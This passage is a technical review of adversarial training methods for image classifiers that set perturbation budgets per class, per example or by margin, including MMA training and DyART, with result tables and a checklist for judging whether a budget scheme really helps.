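The reported gains are modest. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yang and Xu raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.98% to 83.55% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.22% to 49.83%. Ye and colleagues copied these figures from the original paper because they found no public code, so their comparison is not an independent test. Their own method performed almost the same on this network, with 83.44% clean accuracy and 49.92% under AutoAttack.

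A class-wise budget is a compromise between one constant and a separate value for every image. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, multiply the usual budget by a factor that depends on how robust the model currently is on each class:

$$\epsilon_k=(\lambda+r_k)\,\epsilon$$

Here r_k is the robust accuracy on the training images of class k, and λ sets the base level. With λ at 0.5 and a usual budget of 8/255, a class with 70% robust accuracy gets 9.6/255, and a class with 30% gets 6.4/255. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the estimate of r_k is much less noisy than the result of one attack on one image. It also requires no extra attacks, because training already produces the predictions.

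A drawback of class-wise budgets is that a sharp photograph of a cat gets the same budget as a blurred one. Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the differences in robustness between classes, but they also report better overall robustness. Their full method also adjusts the regularisation strength for each class and the averaging of the weights, so their results don't isolate the effect of class-wise budgets.

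### Budgets based on the model's confidence

The cheapest way to set a budget for each image is to use the model's prediction on the clean image. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* does this with the formula

$$\epsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha d_i}$$

where dᵢ is the predicted probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. If the model gives the correct class 0.90 and the next class 0.05, d is 0.85. With α at 0.58, the paper's setting for PGD training on CIFAR-10, the budget is 13.1/255. If the correct class gets 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5, d is −0.1 and the budget is 7.5/255.

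As in instance-adaptive training, images that are easy for the model get larger budgets, but the formula does not depend on whether an attack succeeds. A badly misclassified image still gets a budget of about 4.5/255, whereas instance-adaptive training would use the clean image.

The paper also justifies its budgets differently, arguing that an attack of a given size raises the loss less on a confidently classified image, so such images need a larger perturbation to be useful in training. It does not argue that classes overlap. The proof approximates the rise in loss by the budget times the size of the gradient, and assumes that an image with a higher loss always has a larger gradient. This need not hold for neural networks, so the argument is better read as a rule of thumb.

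A second version of the formula replaces d with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities lie from that of the correct class. It never gives a budget below 8/255. Oddly, with ten classes and α at 0.62, it gives 9.7/255 to an image that the model assigns to a wrong class with full confidence, which is more than the 8/255 it gives to an image that the model is completely undecided about.

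Training uses a budget of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and the formula after that. With a ResNet-18, the first version had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than ordinary PGD training, by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on SVHN and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on SVHN, and rose by 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Each figure is an average of three runs.

However, the ordinary models were trained without the initial 80 epochs at 4/255, so the comparison mixes the effect of this phase with that of the individual budgets. Runs with different values of α help to separate the two effects. The next table gives some of the results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with the range of budgets that each α allows.

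| Training | Possible budgets, in 1/255 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 8 | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| α = 0.10 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 88.93% | 56.25% | 51.67% |
| α = 0.30 | 5.9 to 10.8 | 88.29% | 57.80% | 52.58% |
| α = 0.58 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| α = 1.2 | 2.4 to 26.6 | 83.75% | 59.69% | 53.50% |

At α = 0.10, every budget is close to 8/255, so this run approximates the missing baseline, which would use a constant 8/255 after the same first phase. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than with ordinary training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is about the same. The first phase alone therefore seems to account for the gain in clean accuracy.

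Increasing α from 0.10 to 0.58 then raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Skipping the first phase gives 84.39% clean accuracy, 1.8 points below ordinary training, and 53.87% under AutoAttack, 2.0 points above it. In both comparisons, the individual budgets gain about one point of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

A larger constant budget can produce a similar trade-off, as it did for Gowal and colleagues at 9.6/255. Since most training images end up with a positive d, a larger α also raises the average budget. The paper includes no run with a constant budget above 8/255 after the same first phase, so its results can't show whether the individual budgets matter or only their average.

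In the last row of the table, α = 1.2 gives the highest accuracy against PGD, but accuracy against AutoAttack, the stronger attack, has already fallen from its peak. Choosing α by PGD accuracy would therefore give a model that is worse on both clean images and AutoAttack.

### Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling

Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, also set budgets from the model's predictions, but in the opposite direction. Their formula is

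$$\epsilon_x=\epsilon_{\min}+\lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

where σ(x) is a score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much it can add to the minimum budget. The score is a weighted average of three quantities:

- the size of the loss gradient at the image, which the paper treats as a sign that the decision boundary is close;
- the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure;
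- the variation between predictions when the network randomly switches off some of its units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

All three are high for images that the model finds difficult. If the minimum budget is 4/255 and λ is 8/255, an easy image with a score of 0.1 gets 4.8/255 and a difficult one with a score of 0.9 gets 11.2/255. Instance-adaptive training would tend to give the easy image the larger budget. If large budgets harm images near the boundary, as Balaji and colleagues argue, this formula gives the largest budgets to the images they harm most.

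The score also depends on which other images happen to be in the batch. Before averaging, the method rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the current batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The same image can therefore get a large budget in a batch of easy images and a small one in a batch of difficult images, even if the model has not changed.

The paper bounds the difference between the adaptive training objective and the constant-budget one by a constant times the average difference between their budgets. This shows only that similar budgets give similar objectives. It does not support Mitkiy and colleagues' inference that the adaptive method generalises better, because the bound would hold equally well if the method gave its large budgets to the easy images instead.

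The abstract claims consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 over constant budgets and earlier adaptive methods. This claim needs unusually good evidence because the formula reverses the rule those earlier methods follow. Before adopting the method, a practitioner should look for working code and AutoAttack results, then test it against a constant budget equal to its average budget.

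## Training to enlarge each example's margin

In instance-adaptive training, each image's budget follows its margin on the current model. Ding and colleagues made increasing this margin the training objective. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, finds the nearest point on the decision boundary for each correctly classified image and trains on that point, so the image's budget is its current margin.

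### The objective and its cap

Let S⁺ be the images that the model classifies correctly, S⁻ the images it gets wrong, and dᵢ the margin of image i. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_i\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}J_j$$

where J is an ordinary classification loss, β is its weight and d_max is a cap on the margins worth enlarging. With a cap of 32/255, an image with a margin of 10/255 adds 22/255 to the objective. An image with a margin of 40/255 adds nothing, so training leaves its margin alone. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge yet, so the model first learns to label it correctly.

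The objective sums the margins, so below the cap it favours a larger average margin. MMA training can therefore shrink the margin on one image while enlarging the margins on others. A linear support vector machine instead maximises the smallest margin.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

Gradient descent on this objective requires knowing how a margin changes with the network's weights. Danskin's theorem, which motivates ordinary adversarial training, does not apply here because the set of perturbations that reach the boundary changes with the weights.

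Proposition 2.1 gives the answer for smooth functions. Let L be the highest wrong score minus the correct score, and let δ* be the shortest perturbation that raises L to zero. The gradient of the margin is then

$$\nabla_\theta d=-\,\frac{\left\langle \dfrac{\partial\|\delta^*\|}{\partial\delta},\,\dfrac{\partial L(\delta^*,\theta)}{\partial\delta}\right\rangle}{\left\|\dfrac{\partial L(\delta^*,\theta)}{\partial\delta}\right\|_2^2}\;\frac{\partial L(\delta^*,\theta)}{\partial\theta}$$

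Ding and colleagues print this formula without a minus sign, but the first condition in their proof implies the minus sign. The fraction is positive, so lowering the loss at δ* increases the margin. For the l2 norm, the fraction is one divided by the slope of the loss at the boundary.

Suppose an attacker can move an image in only one direction, and the loss rises by 0.5 for every 1/255 of movement and crosses zero at 6/255. If a training step lowers the loss at 6/255 by 0.2, the attacker has to move the image another 0.4/255 to reach zero, so the margin grows to 6.4/255. If the loss rises by 2 for every 1/255 instead, the same reduction adds only 0.1/255 to the margin. Training at a constant budget lowers the loss at some other distance, which does not guarantee that the margin grows.

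The proposition assumes that the nearest boundary point is unique and that both the loss and the norm have continuous second derivatives. The l-infinity norm and networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, don't have continuous second derivatives. A weaker result for ReLU networks is that some small change to the weights lowers the loss at δ* and enlarges the margin. Neither result covers a real training step, which averages over many images and may be large enough to create a new nearest error in a different direction.

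### The soft logit margin loss

The loss L depends on only one wrong class at a time. When a different wrong class takes the lead, its gradient jumps, and Ding and colleagues found that these jumps made training unstable. They replaced the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores:

$$L_{\mathrm{SLM}}=\log\sum_{j\ne y}\exp(f_j)-f_y$$

Here f_j is the model's score for class j, and y is the correct class. This soft logit margin loss is never smaller than L and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, or about 2.2 for ten classes.

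The soft loss is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 50%, so it can be positive while the correct class still has the highest score. For example, if the correct class scores 3, two wrong classes score 2.5 each, and the other scores are negligible, the correct class leads with a probability of 45% but the soft loss is 0.19. The soft boundary, where the soft loss is zero, therefore lies at or before the true one, and the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin.

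MMA training uses cross-entropy for the weight update. The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the soft loss times the total probability of the wrong classes. That probability is one half for every image on the soft boundary, so using cross-entropy instead of the soft loss doesn't favour some images over others. However, MMA training leaves out the division by the slope in Proposition 2.1, so it doesn't follow the gradient of the margin exactly.

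### One training step

The algorithm stores a perturbation length for each training image and handles each batch as follows:

1. Classify the clean images, and use the ordinary cross-entropy loss for any that the model gets wrong.
2. Attack each remaining image with PGD, using its stored length as the budget.
3. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and search along it for the point where the soft loss is zero. If the attack failed, search outwards, up to 1.05 times the cap. If it succeeded, search back towards the clean image.
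4. Store the length found, for use in the next epoch.
5. If that length is below the cap, add the boundary point to the batch.
6. Update the weights, giving the correctly classified images one third of their clean loss and the boundary points two thirds of theirs.

On CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the stored length. The search bisects the remaining interval ten times.

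Suppose the cap is 32/255, an image has a stored length of 8/255, and the attack at that length fails. The search then covers 8/255 to 33.6/255. If the soft loss crosses zero at 11/255, the first three trials, at 20.8/255, 14.4/255 and 11.2/255, are too long, and the fourth, at 9.6/255, is too short. After ten halvings, the remaining interval is 0.025/255 wide.

The algorithm stores 11/255 and trains on the boundary point. The cross-entropy loss there is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the clean loss is 0.105, and the image contributes 0.105/3 + 2 × 0.69/3, or about 0.50, to the training loss. In the next epoch, the attack on this image starts with a budget of 11/255.

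If the search finds no crossing before 33.6/255, training treats the image as past the cap and counts only a third of its clean loss.

The search follows a single line, so it can miss a nearer boundary point in another direction. The stored length can therefore overestimate the margin but not underestimate it, apart from the bisection's tiny error. The bisection adds little computation because it needs only forward passes.

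### Why clean images stay in the loss

An earlier version of the method used only the boundary points and the misclassified images. Ding and colleagues found that this made the loss very flat around the training images. PGD makes little progress on a flat loss, so the attack became weaker and the search found worse boundary points. Ding and colleagues added the clean loss to make the loss surface steeper.

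The model trained with a cap of 32/255 and no added clean loss had 53.70% accuracy against direct PGD at 8/255. Adding perturbations transferred from other models lowered this to 46.31%, so direct PGD had missed many errors. When the clean loss was included in training, adding the transferred perturbations lowered accuracy from 50.20% to 47.18%, a drop of 3.0 points instead of 7.4.

Oddly, the extra weight on clean images lowered clean accuracy from 86.11% to 84.36% and raised accuracy at 16/255 from 15.98% to 18.91%. Ding and colleagues explain that a steeper loss lets PGD find stronger attacks during training, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness. Accuracy at 16/255 also rose in a second pair of runs, but at 8/255 the extra weight raised accuracy by 0.9 points in one pair and lowered it by 1.2 in the other.

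They also doubt that gradient masking explains the remaining gap, because an attack that uses no gradients found no errors that PGD had missed. However, that test covered only 100 images, and the transferred perturbations did find errors that PGD had missed.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy under the same combination of direct and transferred PGD attacks that Ding and colleagues used for their constant-budget models.

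| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% |

At 8/255, MMA training does about as well as PGD training at a constant 8/255, which scored 46.47%. A second MMA run with a cap of 32/255 scored 45.95%, so the ranking of the two methods could easily change.

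MMA training looks better against larger attacks. With a constant budget, Ding and colleagues had to train at 12/255 to reach 18.67% robust accuracy at 16/255, and clean accuracy was only 77.86%. The MMA model with a cap of 32/255 was about as robust at 16/255, and its clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher.

TRADES does better than that MMA model on clean images and at every attack size in the table except 16/255, where it is 0.7 points behind. At 8/255 its lead is 5.7 points. The TRADES model was downloaded, so differences in the network or training recipe could explain some of the lead.

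MMA training did worse than ordinary adversarial training in a stricter test. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, used MMA training with a cap of 32/255 on a larger network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 44.02%, compared with 53.20% for ordinary adversarial training.

On MNIST, the benefit of MMA training depends on the norm. With l-infinity attacks, adversarial training with a budget that ramped up to 0.45 reached 98.89% clean accuracy and 87.28% accuracy against attacks of size 0.4, compared with 98.95% and 85.24% for MMA training. Ding and colleagues suggest that this task is easy enough for one schedule to suit every image.

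With l2 attacks, MMA training with a cap of 4 gave higher accuracy than training at a constant budget of 3, both on clean images and at all four attack sizes tested. Clean accuracy was 98.71% compared with 97.14%, and accuracy at a budget of 2 was 74.01% compared with 71.03%. Transferred attacks barely changed the MMA model's scores, so this result is more reliable than the CIFAR-10 ones.

### Does it rescue the images with the smallest margins?

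When Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models under the l2 norm, a constant budget of 2.5 left 37.8% of the tracked training images with margins below 0.05, while MMA training with a cap of 3 left 20.4%. They conclude that ordinary adversarial training stops enlarging the margins of hard images, while MMA training continues to enlarge them.

Most of this difference may reflect the models' different clean accuracy, since misclassified images are counted as having zero margin. The constant-budget model misclassified 35% of test images, compared with 18% for the MMA model. A fairer comparison would use a constant budget that gives clean accuracy similar to the MMA model's.

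Another experiment in the same paper allows one. For each of the first 1,000 test images, an attack searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed the model's prediction. The third column gives the 25th percentile of these perturbation sizes, or margins.

| Training | Clean | 25th percentile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| MMA, cap 2.0 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
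| MMA, cap 3.0 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Constant 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.19 |

Training at a constant budget of 1.0 gives almost the same margins as MMA training with a cap of 2.0, and slightly larger ones among the weakest quarter of images. MMA training therefore did not help hard images more than a well-chosen constant budget. The largest mean margin in the table also comes from a constant budget, but that budget severely reduces clean accuracy.

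### How much the cap matters

Ding and colleagues claim that MMA training is insensitive to its cap, while ordinary adversarial training depends heavily on its budget. The claim is mostly true for caps that are too large. Raising the cap from 20/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and changed accuracy at 8/255 by 0.3 points. Ordinary PGD training collapsed at a constant budget of 24/255.

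The difference arises because a constant budget of 32/255 attacks every image at 32/255, whereas a cap of 32/255 only sets how large an image's margin must be before training ignores it. An image with a margin of 5/255 is trained at 5/255 under any of the three caps.

The cap still affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points but increased accuracy at 8/255 by 3.8 points and at 16/255 by 7.5. The 12/255 cap gave the lowest accuracy at 8/255, so a cap only slightly above the evaluated budget was too small in this comparison. For testing at 8/255, 20/255 would be a reasonable first cap to try, followed by larger or smaller ones depending on how much clean accuracy matters.

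With l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, raising the cap from 1 to 2 increased accuracy at an attack size of 1 from 37.75% to 45.66%, and raising it to 3 added less than a point. Clean accuracy fell by about six points as the cap rose from 1 to 3. The cap is therefore easier to choose than a constant budget, but it still needs a small sweep.

### DyART and the movement of the boundary

Enlarging one image's margin can shrink another's, because all images share the same weights. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens in ordinary adversarial training. They defined the speed of the decision boundary as the rate at which an image's margin changes during a weight update:

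$$s=\frac{\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}$$

Here φ is the correct score minus the highest wrong score, x̂ is the nearest boundary point and θ′ is the direction and rate of the weight update. The numerator is how fast the update raises φ at x̂, and the denominator is the slope of φ at that point. For the l-infinity norm, q is 1, so the slope is the sum of the absolute gradient values. A negative speed means the boundary is moving towards the image.

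In one experiment, two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on clean images and the other adversarially, each received a single adversarial training step at 8/255. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second ended up closer to the decision boundary, even though the step had used those same images. The experiment covered only one batch per network, so it shows that adversarial training can shrink margins it is meant to enlarge, but not how much this matters over a full run.

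Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives each margin R a cost and trains to reduce it:

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} & R<r_0\\[2pt] 0 & R\ge r_0\end{cases}$$

The threshold r₀ plays the same role as the cap in MMA training. The loss falls more steeply at small margins, so training prioritizes images with small margins. DyART also divides by the slope, a step that MMA training omits, and its formula for the margin gradient covers the l-infinity norm.

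DyART finds boundary points with 20 steps of a modified version of FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. Ordinary FAB needs a separate gradient for each class. DyART avoids this by using a soft boundary like the one in MMA training, except that it multiplies the scores by 5 inside the exponential and divides the logarithm by 5. With ten classes, the softened score gap then differs from the true gap by at most 0.44, rather than 2.2.

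Training starts with ten epochs on clean images, because only correctly classified images have a margin to enlarge. The clean loss continues afterwards, alongside the margin cost. Here are some of the AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
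| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

DyART's robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher than ordinary adversarial training's at 8/255 and 4.7 points higher at 16/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was within half a point of TRADES's, and its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, DyART had 49.71% clean accuracy and 18.02% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 48.09% and 16.46% for ordinary adversarial training. These gains are modest but hold under AutoAttack, unlike those of many per-example methods.

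Giving priority to small margins probably explains little of the gain at 8/255. In the main CIFAR-10 runs, α is 3 and the threshold r₀ is 16/255. If margins are on the same 0-to-1 scale as the threshold, then before the division by the slope, an image at the boundary has a gradient weight of 1, and one at the threshold still has a weight of e^(−3 × 0.063), or about 0.83.

An experiment with different values of α points the same way. It used a different normalisation layer and half as many epochs, and DyART's accuracy under attack was lower than in the main runs:

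| Value of α | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no priority) | 83.85% | 49.65% | 17.76% |
| 5 | 85.05% | 49.60% | 17.06% |
| 8 | 85.64% | 50.03% | 16.55% |

Giving small margins more priority raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy against large attacks, but barely changed accuracy at 8/255. Even without this priority, DyART was 3.4 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 in this setting.

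In the network trained on clean images, a DyART step moved the decision boundary closer to 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255, while an ordinary adversarial step moved it closer to 29.2%. The two steps also differed in loss, attack and gradient, so this comparison does not show which difference lowered the percentage.

### A comparison of simple and complex margin methods

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, investigated which parts of DyART matter. They started from a simpler method from Elsayed and colleagues (2018), which estimates an image's margin without running an attack. It divides the correct class's lead over another class by the slope of that lead at the clean image. If the lead is 2 and falls by 0.5 for every 1/255, the estimated margin is 4/255.

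They then added DyART's parts to this method: initial training on clean images, the exponential cost, FAB in place of the estimate, and the soft boundary. All the models were VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at 8/255. For each variant, the table gives the run with the highest accuracy against Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Method | Clean | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
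| Simple method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With initial clean training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With clean training and exponential cost, margin weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With clean training and exponential cost, margin weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

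Brooks and colleagues draw four conclusions: initial clean training helps, prioritizing small margins helps, a more accurate margin estimate does not necessarily help, and an accurate margin gradient helps a great deal. The first three rest on the Auto-PGD scores of models whose accuracy falls to almost zero under AutoAttack. Those scores measure resistance to one attack, so they cannot show which parts of the method improve robustness.

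The simple method may produce false scores because of how it computes its gradient. To save computation, it treats the slope as a constant when updating the weights. Doubling all of a network's output scores doubles both the lead and the slope, so the true margin stays the same. But with the slope held constant, the update treats the doubled lead as a doubled margin. Training can therefore keep inflating the output scores without moving the boundary, which can cause gradient masking. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the 49.26% score, which came with the larger weight on the margin loss.

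The fourth conclusion is more plausible, because DyART is the only method in the table that follows the margin gradient and the only one with substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. But no run added only the margin gradient to the simple method, so the gain could depend on the combination of DyART's parts. The comparison also lacks a VGG-16 trained with ordinary PGD, which would show whether DyART is worth its extra complexity on this network.

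DyART's results varied widely with its settings. The run with the highest clean accuracy in the same search reached 84.89% on clean images and 18.77% against Auto-PGD, but only 0.01% against AutoAttack.

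## Checking whether a scheduled or per-example budget has helped

A new way of setting the training budget can look better for reasons unrelated to the budget. The model trained the old way may have overfitted, the two runs may differ in some other setting, or the attack may be too weak. Even a real gain in clean accuracy may come only from a lower average budget. The checks below are listed in the order to do them, starting with decisions that must be made before training.

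### Fix the test in advance

Before training, it helps to write down the norm, the evaluated budget, the attack, the test images and the rule for choosing which saved model to score. When two models' accuracy curves cross, as they do for the models that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 and 16/255, anyone who picks the evaluated budget afterwards can make either model look better.

Rounding the budget can change a model's accuracy by at least as much as some of the gains claimed for budget schedules. RobustBench marks the leaderboard entries, including TRADES, that use a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the accuracy of that TRADES model falls by about 4.5 points for each 1/255, so rounding the budget down raises its accuracy by about 0.4 points.

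### Match everything except the budget

Comparing a new model with a published score is risky, because the two training recipes rarely match. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compared the settings in the TRADES code with those of Rice and colleagues, who studied overfitting in adversarial training. The two differ in three small ways:

- the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is 0.0002 in one and 0.0005 in the other;
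- the attack's random start comes from a normal distribution in one and a uniform distribution in the other;
- while making the attack, one runs batch normalisation (layers that rescale the network's internal values) in test mode and the other in training mode.

On CIFAR-10, differences in code, network, number of epochs and attack can change robust accuracy by 5 points. Someone looking for a one-point gain from a scheduled or per-example budget therefore has to retrain the constant-budget model with all four kept the same.

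Compute is harder to match when a method needs extra attacks, as instance-adaptive training does. Giving the constant-budget model more attack steps would equalise the compute but might not help it much. Wang and Zhang trained one CIFAR-10 model with seven attack steps of size 2/255 and another with two steps of size 8/255, and the models' accuracies under 100-step PGD were 47.2% and 46.2%. It would be better to use the spare compute to train more constant-budget models, which the comparison needs anyway.

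Each method also needs several training runs. Gowal and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points across runs, which means two single runs of the same method will differ by more than 0.6 points about one time in twenty. Averaging three runs of each method lowers this threshold to about 0.4 points.

Tuning can also create a false gain. If someone tries 20 equally good settings of a new method, the highest score will be about 0.4 points above the average by luck. Retraining the top-scoring setting with new random seeds removes this advantage if the new scores replace the old one.

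### A worked audit

Suppose a constant budget of 8/255 gives 84.0% clean accuracy and 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a per-example method gives 88.0% and 49.0%. The per-example method has gained four points of clean accuracy and lost one point of robust accuracy. Instance-adaptive training had a similar result with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

One can test whether a smaller constant budget would have given the same result as a scheduled or per-example budget by training the network at 7/255, 6/255 and 5/255 and attacking every model at 8/255. The table shows two invented outcomes.

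| Constant budget | Clean, case A | Robust, case A | Clean, case B | Robust, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| 7/255 | 86.0% | 49.6% | 85.2% | 49.0% |
| 6/255 | 88.2% | 48.6% | 86.6% | 47.6% |
| 5/255 | 90.0% | 46.8% | 88.2% | 45.6% |

The next step is to estimate the robust accuracy of a constant-budget model at the method's clean accuracy of 88.0%. In case A, that point is 2.0/2.2, or 91%, of the way from the 7/255 model to the 6/255 model. Robust accuracy there is about 49.6 − 0.91 × 1.0 = 48.7%, so the method is 0.3 points ahead. If each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the standard error of this lead is about 0.2 points. The method may therefore be no better than a constant budget of 6.1/255, and training a model at that budget would test this directly.

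In case B, the method's clean accuracy of 88.0% is 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%, of the way from that of the 6/255 model to that of the 5/255 model. Linear interpolation puts the robust accuracy of a constant budget at that point at about 47.6 − 0.875 × 2.0 = 45.9%, so the method leads by 3.1 points. That is far more than the noise, and no constant budget in the sweep comes close to matching the method on both clean and robust accuracy.

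Case B still does not prove that the right images received the right budgets. A second training run can test this by randomly shuffling the budgets that the method assigned in each epoch among the training images. The shuffle keeps the average and spread of the budgets the same and removes only the match between image and budget. If the shuffled run does as well, the method's way of judging images contributes nothing. For a schedule, the equivalent test uses the same budgets in random order, much like the random budgets that Ngnawé and colleagues tried in fine-tuning.

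The baseline should also include any other change that comes with the method, such as the clean copies of misclassified images in instance-adaptive training.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls late in a long training run. This distorts any comparison of final models, because two methods can overfit at different speeds.

For example, suppose a constant-budget run peaks at 52% robust accuracy at epoch 105 and ends at 47%. A run with a long ramp also peaks at 52% but ends at 49.5%, because it spends fewer epochs at the full budget. The ramp's final model is 2.5 points better, but stopping the constant-budget run at its peak would have given 52% in about half the time. Early stopping likewise removed most of the lead that delayed adversarial training had given Gupta and colleagues' ResNet-18.

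Overfitting can also distort the fixed-budget frontier. On CIFAR-10, it tends to get worse as the budget rises towards 8/255, so evaluating only the final models understates how well the larger constant budgets can perform. Clean accuracy also often keeps improving after robust accuracy has peaked. A late model from one run can therefore have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than an early model from another, even if the two methods are identical.

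Choosing the epoch by accuracy on the test images would favor epochs that scored well by chance. The remedy is to set aside some training images, attack them after each epoch at the budget used for evaluation, and keep the model that does best on them. Reporting the final model's score also helps, since a method that reduces overfitting will show a smaller gap between its best and final models.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. RobustBench lists two constant-budget models, one from Mądry and colleagues and a newer one from Rice and colleagues, who stopped training early. The first has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the second has 85.34% and 53.42%. A new method with 50% robust accuracy would therefore beat the first baseline but not the second. The newer model is also twice as wide, so early stopping explains only part of the difference between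 them.

### Accuracy at every attack size

A plot of accuracy against attack size shows at which sizes a model has improved. For a target of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, measurements at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16/255 are enough for most purposes. The measurements above the target show whether the model loses its robustness just past its training budget, as the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues did.

The plot can also show that the attack is failing. If accuracy rises with the budget, or is still above chance at a budget of 128/255, which is large enough to turn every image the same flat grey, the attack has missed perturbations that would fool the model.

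Averages over attack sizes, such as expected robustness, can hide a loss of accuracy at the target size. Suppose the target is 8/255, and one model has accuracies of 85%, 68% and 50% at 0, 4/255 and 8/255, while another has 90%, 70% and 45%. The trapezoidal average is 67.75% for the first model and 68.75% for the second, so the second has a higher average by one point but is five points less accurate at the target. The same happened in nine of the fine-tuning comparisons by Ngnawé and colleagues at a target of 4/255.

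Average accuracy across perturbation budgets is a reasonable measure when smaller attacks matter, but it should be reported with the accuracy at the target budget. MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard that tests models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, has separate rankings for average and worst-case performance.

### Scores before and after AutoAttack

The last check is to run AutoAttack on every model in the comparison, including those trained with a constant budget. Testing on 1,000 images instead of CIFAR-10's full 10,000 saves time, but each score then has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the models should at least be tested on the same 1,000 images.

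Croce and Hein ran it on models trained with MMA training and with Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training, but not with Customized Adversarial Training or instance-adaptive training. Those last two methods were also not on the RobustBench leaderboard in late 2020. The figures for Customized Adversarial Training come from the re-run by Ye and colleagues, so the earlier score in that row is their own PGD result. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

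| Method | Clean | Earlier score | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% | −5.7 |
| Bilateral, model A | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% | −29.3 |
| Bilateral, model B | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | −40.0 |
| Customized, re-run | – | 66.11% | 16.76% | −49.4 |
| Instance-adaptive, WideResNet | 90.67% or 91.34% | 46.54% | Not tested | – |

The names of both bilateral models end in 4, which probably means they were trained with a budget of 4/255. If so, these are the models that made training at half the evaluation budget look best in Wang and Zhang's sweep. Their robust accuracy is well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model, but their clean accuracy is higher. A small constant budget might give a similar balance between clean and robust accuracy, so the sweep is no longer good evidence for halving the budget.

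MMA training also scored below the Mądry model, but it used a much narrower network. When Xu and colleagues used the same network for both methods, MMA training still scored below ordinary adversarial training, so network size doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Where the missing accuracy went

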